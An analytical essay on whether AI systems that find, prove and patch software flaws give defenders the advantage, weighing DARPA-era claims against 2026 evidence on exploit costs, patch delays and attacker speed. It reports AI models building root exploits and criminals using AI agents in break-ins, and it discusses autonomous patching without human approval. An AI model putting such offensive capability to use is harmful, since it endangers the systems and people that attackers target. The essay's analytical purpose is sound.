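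Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports work on a larger scale by OpenAI, whose unreleased model built working root exploits for 948 different kernel flaws in one scan, at about $1,280 each. The total of $1.2 million is less than Mayhem's prize. An exploit that gives root access is much stronger proof than a crash, and these worked on software in daily use. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, described the flaws as "found and fixed". But maintainers still have to accept a fix after a laboratory writes it, so the 948 is not comparable with Microsoft's 38 as a count of patches.

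AI is less reliable at proving flaws that another AI has reported. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) introduces ReproCue, a group of AI agents that learns from old flaws how to trigger new ones in each part of the kernel. It produced working demonstrations for 49 of 100 recent AI reports. Maintainers answered 35 of the 49 and confirmed 34.

Some of the other 51 reports may also have been real, because ReproCue failed to demonstrate 36 of 100 flaws already known to be real. If the flaws in the AI reports were as hard to demonstrate as those, about 77 of the 100 reports would be real (49 divided by 0.64). This is only a rough estimate, but it shows why failure to demonstrate a flaw is a poor reason to discard a report.

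Linux maintainers were accepting many machine-written patches by this time. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that AI fixes drove most of the progress in a new kernel version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. This is better evidence for automatic patching than any contest, since the maintainers have to maintain the code they accept. They still have to review the patches, however, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed" by the flaws that AI was finding.

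### Finding, proving and patching against the claim

Walker was right that machines could find software flaws. They now search code of the size and complexity that he said was beyond them in 2016, and they find flaws that its developers had not found, though nobody knows how many flaws the machines still miss.

Machines have come nearly as far in proving flaws. The 948 root exploits go beyond anything Walker asked for in the contest, where a machine only had to show it could control a small program. ReproCue's results show that a machine can flag a real flaw and still fail to demonstrate it, and someone then has to decide whether the report deserves attention.

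Machines have met only part of Walker's claim through patching. They can write patches in under an hour, and maintainers accept many of them, which is far more than Walker could show in 2016. But he wanted machines to decide for themselves when to install a patch. The systems of 2025 handed their patches to a referee, and the kernel fixes went to maintainers, so these machines did not have to install a patch on a running network and deal with the consequences if it failed. The 2016 final did test that decision, and most of the machines in it would have scored higher by doing nothing.

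## Do faster fixes give defenders the advantage?

Faster fixes help defenders most when whoever writes the patch can also install it immediately, or can remove the flaw before the software goes on sale. Evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers currently have the advantage when software is already running in hospitals, factories and offices.

### Getting the patch installed

Walker's 336 days end when a patch exists, but a patch works only once someone installs it. Hospitals take an average of 491 days to install one, according to industry data that Jennifer Roberts of the US health research agency ARPA-H cited in CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching as the industry knows* (2025). If a hospital waits 336 days for a patch and then takes 491 days to install it, the flaw stays open for 827 days. Machines that produced the patch instantly would cut that total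 by only 41%.

The remaining 59% may also be the more dangerous part, because a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who still runs the old one. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers found hackers are getting better at using AI for this. In the first eight months of 2026, attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute the increase to fast, targeted attacks on high-risk flaws rather than a flood of new zero-days.

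Faster patch-writing could therefore make things worse for an organisation that installs patches slowly. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. A hospital that installs the same number of patches every month falls further behind as that number grows, and each patch it hasn't installed gives attackers a clue to a flaw the hospital still has.

Attackers are well ahead of defenders on speed. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports that, among 332 exploited flaws, attacks began within a day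 of publication for 36% and within a week for another 27%.

The ratings agency Moody's put the median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit at 87 days, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws detected on their systems, and that repairs were taking longer than before. The figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws overstate the danger to any one organisation, because they record the first attack anywhere and leave out flaws that nobody exploits. But an organisation that takes 87 days to patch a flaw still gives attackers about 80 days after the first week to reach it.

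The best reply is that Walker wanted machines to install patches as well as write them. He told reporters in July 2016 that machines should decide "how to manage that patching process autonomously", according to Pellerin (2016). His plan therefore addressed delays in deploying patches, although he left those delays out of his arithmetic.

Whether a machine can do this depends on who controls the computers. A cloud provider runs its software on its own servers, so it can replace a faulty program without asking its customers to do anything. Browser makers can do nearly the same, because browsers download updates in the background and apply them at the next restart. In both cases one organisation writes, tests and sends out the patch, and it causes most of the remaining delay.

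Hospitals and industrial sites are much harder to patch quickly. Roberts said in the DARPA podcast that a hospital has many types of device and needs them to work around the clock. Staff cannot restart a ventilator to install a patch while a patient is using it. Many devices also accept only updates signed by their manufacturer, so a hospital's own autonomous system could write a correct patch and still be unable to install it. The 300,000 traffic signals in the United States run on old software from dozens of suppliers. The officials quoted by CyberScoop also named regulation and legal liability as obstacles.

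A virtual patch partly avoids these obstacles. It is a rule that blocks an attack before it reaches the faulty program, leaving the program unchanged. CrowdSec distributes such rules to hundreds of thousands of servers. A hospital could put one in front of a scanner without restarting the scanner or asking its manufacturer. But the rule works only if it matches the attack, and an attacker who finds another way to trigger the same flaw may get past it.

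### Attackers can use the same machines

A machine that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Walker's answer was to give the technology to everybody. He told MIT Technology Review and other reporters in July 2016 that if it is open to all, misuse will not be feasible because "the bugs that will be found will already have been patched".

This answer works only if defenders search first and find what the attackers would find. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and the defender's machine and the attacker's machine each find any given flaw with a probability of 90%. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the defender misses a flaw and the attacker finds it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 10 flaws is

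1 − 0.91¹⁰ = 61%

and one flaw may be all the attacker needs. With 100 flaws it is almost certain. If both machines find exactly the same flaws, however, the attacker is left with nothing. Real searches probably fall somewhere in between, since two copies of one tool will tend to find the same easy flaws.

The defender can improve these odds by searching again before release, when the attacker does not yet have the program. A second independent search of the same quality would cut the 61% to about 9%. Defenders also have the source code, which attackers often lack. Walker has worked on this kind of search since he left DARPA. His projects at Microsoft included an open-source platform that lets developers fuzz their own programs.

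The defender has no such head start with software already in use. Both sides can search it for flaws at the same time, but the defender must also get the patch installed on every machine, because one unpatched machine is enough for the attacker.

Falling exploit prices are a further problem for Walker's case. He wanted each exploit to work only once, so that attackers could no longer spread its cost over many targets, but this deters them only while exploits are expensive. The Linux root exploits that OpenAI's model built in 2026 cost only about $1,280 each, so an attacker who needed a new one for every target would still spend less per target than the $2,000 in Walker's example. The comparison is rough, because an intruder usually needs some access to a machine before a root exploit is useful, and the supply of flaws shrinks as maintainers fix them.

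David Weston, head of AI security at Microsoft, where Walker works, made much the same point in August 2026. He said that defenders had counted on powerful exploits being rare and costly, and that AI had ended that, according to SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026).

Criminals have begun to use AI to find new flaws. In May 2026 Google described the first confirmed case in which criminals used AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a web-based tool for managing computers. The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but mistakes in how they set it up probably interfered with that plan.

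Most AI-assisted attacks are less inventive. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in them since September. The attackers use AI agents built for red teams, such as Artex, which was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They exploit no new kinds of weakness, and for now they are noisy enough on a network for defenders to detect them easily.

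The rise started from a low level. Townsend reports that Rapid7 found AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, though investigators may miss it when an attacker uses AI only to prepare. AI's hacking ability is also growing quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by early December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking.

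David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server can move on to the next target, but a defender whose agent crashes one has to answer to its users, so defenders have more reason to keep a person in charge.

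AI also helps defenders. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Walker may be right in the long run if defenders keep removing old flaws faster than developers add new ones. But until users install the fixes, attackers can choose from a growing list of published flaws.

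### Whether speed is the right target

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, rejects the idea that defenders need AI to match attackers' speed. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he argues that attacks have been automated for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected 10% of the internet in under a day. In 2003 the Slammer worm doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within 10 minutes. Language models are far slower than that. According to Hutchins, the defenses that stop even the fastest attacks are mostly old ideas, and none requires AI.

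Hutchins was responding to security companies' marketing, but his objection applies equally to Walker's 2014 statement that full automation was the only effective approach. Slammer shows why ordinary precautions can beat speed. It reached Microsoft's database software through a network port that few outsiders needed to use. A firewall that blocked the port stopped the worm, even if the owner had not patched the software or had never heard of the flaw. Martin reports that the NCSC likewise said good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

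However, Walker was talking about unknown flaws, and the two most famous worms on Hutchins's list used flaws that were already known. Microsoft patched the flaw behind Slammer in July 2002, six months before the worm appeared, and the flaw behind WannaCry in March 2017, two months before that outbreak. Both worms spread because people had not installed the patches, so a machine that only found flaws and wrote patches would have made no difference. The Morris worm fits Walker's argument better, because it used flaws that had no patch, and programmers had to write fixes while it spread.

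If a worm as fast as Slammer used a zero-day, the number of infected machines would grow about fivefold in the 20 seconds Walker imagined for a patch. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge took 45 minutes on average to write one, and by then the worm would have run out of targets. A repair would help only if it took seconds, and only on networks the worm had not yet reached. For flaws that attackers take days to exploit, a patch installed within a few hours would be soon enough.

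Attacks on flaws that have no patch yet are common enough to matter. Google's security company Mandiant estimated in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before a patch was available. In 2018 it began on average 63 days after, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Because these figures are means, a few attacks that started months early could have put the 2025 average before the patch date even if most attacks started after it. The NCSC's "nearly everything" also needs some caution, because an agency hears only about attacks that somebody noticed, and a careful intruder with a zero-day is harder to notice than a noisy AI agent.

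Even perfect patching would not prevent most break-ins. Kutscher reports that 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an exploit, so at least two-thirds began with something else, such as a deceptive phone call or access bought from another criminal. Hutchins gives the example of the Emotet malware, which infected 1.6 million computers without relying on software flaws to spread. It stole people's email and sent convincing messages to their contacts.

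In December the NCSC told organisations both to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Reducing exposure protects against flaws nobody has found yet, but some systems have to stay reachable, and fast patching protects those.

Weston proposed another alternative to speed, which is to write software with fewer flaws. He argued that even a quick patch leaves attackers some time, so the effort AI saves should go into building safer software. One way is to use a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents a program from writing outside the space set aside for its data. In ordinary Rust, the overlong message in the earlier example would stop the program instead of being written past that space.

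Google's results suggest that this works. SiliconANGLE reports that memory-safety flaws fell from about 75% of the company's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, and that Google found none in 5 million new lines written in safer languages. A share can fall without the number of flaws falling, but if the number of other flaws stayed constant, a drop from 75% to 20% would mean about 6 memory-safety flaws for every 75 in 2019. Safer languages would still leave other flaws, such as faulty login checks like the one that criminals exploited with AI in 2026.

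Weston's other method, formal verification, is the kind of mathematical proof Walker described to the commission. It can rule out more kinds of flaw, but its main drawback has been the cost of expert labour. Rob McHenry, DARPA's acting director in 2025, said language models could now produce and check the proofs, and that this could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities", according to CyberScoop. But a proof covers only the properties somebody has written down, so a program can satisfy them and still do something its owner did not intend.

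Walker praised this work at the award ceremony in August 2016, where he presented a quadcopter whose control software DARPA had helped to verify, according to the Department of War. He also looked forward to it being "easy to write defensible code". Safer construction and fast repair are therefore compatible in his argument. Safer construction is better for new programs because it avoids flaws that would otherwise need patching. It doesn't help old software until somebody rewrites it, and until then the owners of traffic signals and medical devices need patches.

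### When the patch itself does the damage

A machine that installs patches without human approval may break a working system. At the August 2016 ceremony, Walker imagined a text message from a machine that had written a patch, but he did not say the machine had installed it. In his later version, the machine deployed the patch in 20 seconds and only then called the manager. Today's systems mostly stop after writing the patch and leave people, such as the Linux maintainers, to decide whether to accept it.

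A faulty automatic update can do a lot of damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' computers a file that helped its software recognise attacks. The file was faulty, but a bug in an automatic check let it through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. People wrote that file, and it did not patch a flaw, but a bad patch written by a machine could get past a faulty check and spread in the same way.

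The usual remedy is to install an update in stages. If a company with 10 million customer machines updates 1% of them and waits an hour, a patch that crashes computers takes down 100,000 instead of 10 million. The other 99% wait an extra hour for protection. That is very little compared with 87 days, but it would be far too long against a worm like Slammer. Staging also catches only faults that show up quickly, so it would miss a patch that leaves the flaw open or corrupts a few records a week.

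Because Walker's machine works for a single owner, a bad patch would at first affect only that owner's network. This is safer than one company updating millions of computers at once, but it becomes less safe if thousands of owners use copies of the same machine, because all the copies may make the same mistake on the same day.

For most flaws, waiting for a person to review the patch is probably the better choice. Google counted more than 25,000 disclosed flaws in January, July and August 2026 alone, and attackers are known to have exploited 141 of those disclosed from January to August. That is fewer than one in 180, and the chance that attackers would use a given flaw against any particular owner was lower still. If one patch in 100 breaks something important, installing every patch unreviewed may well cause more breakdowns than it prevents break-ins, though a break-in can do far more damage.

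Automatic patching is easier to justify once an attack has started. In Walker's 20-second scenario, the intruder is already inside, so the owner knows the danger is real and may lose more machines by waiting. A hospital could reasonably let a machine patch its office computers at that point but still require a person to approve patches to the ventilators.
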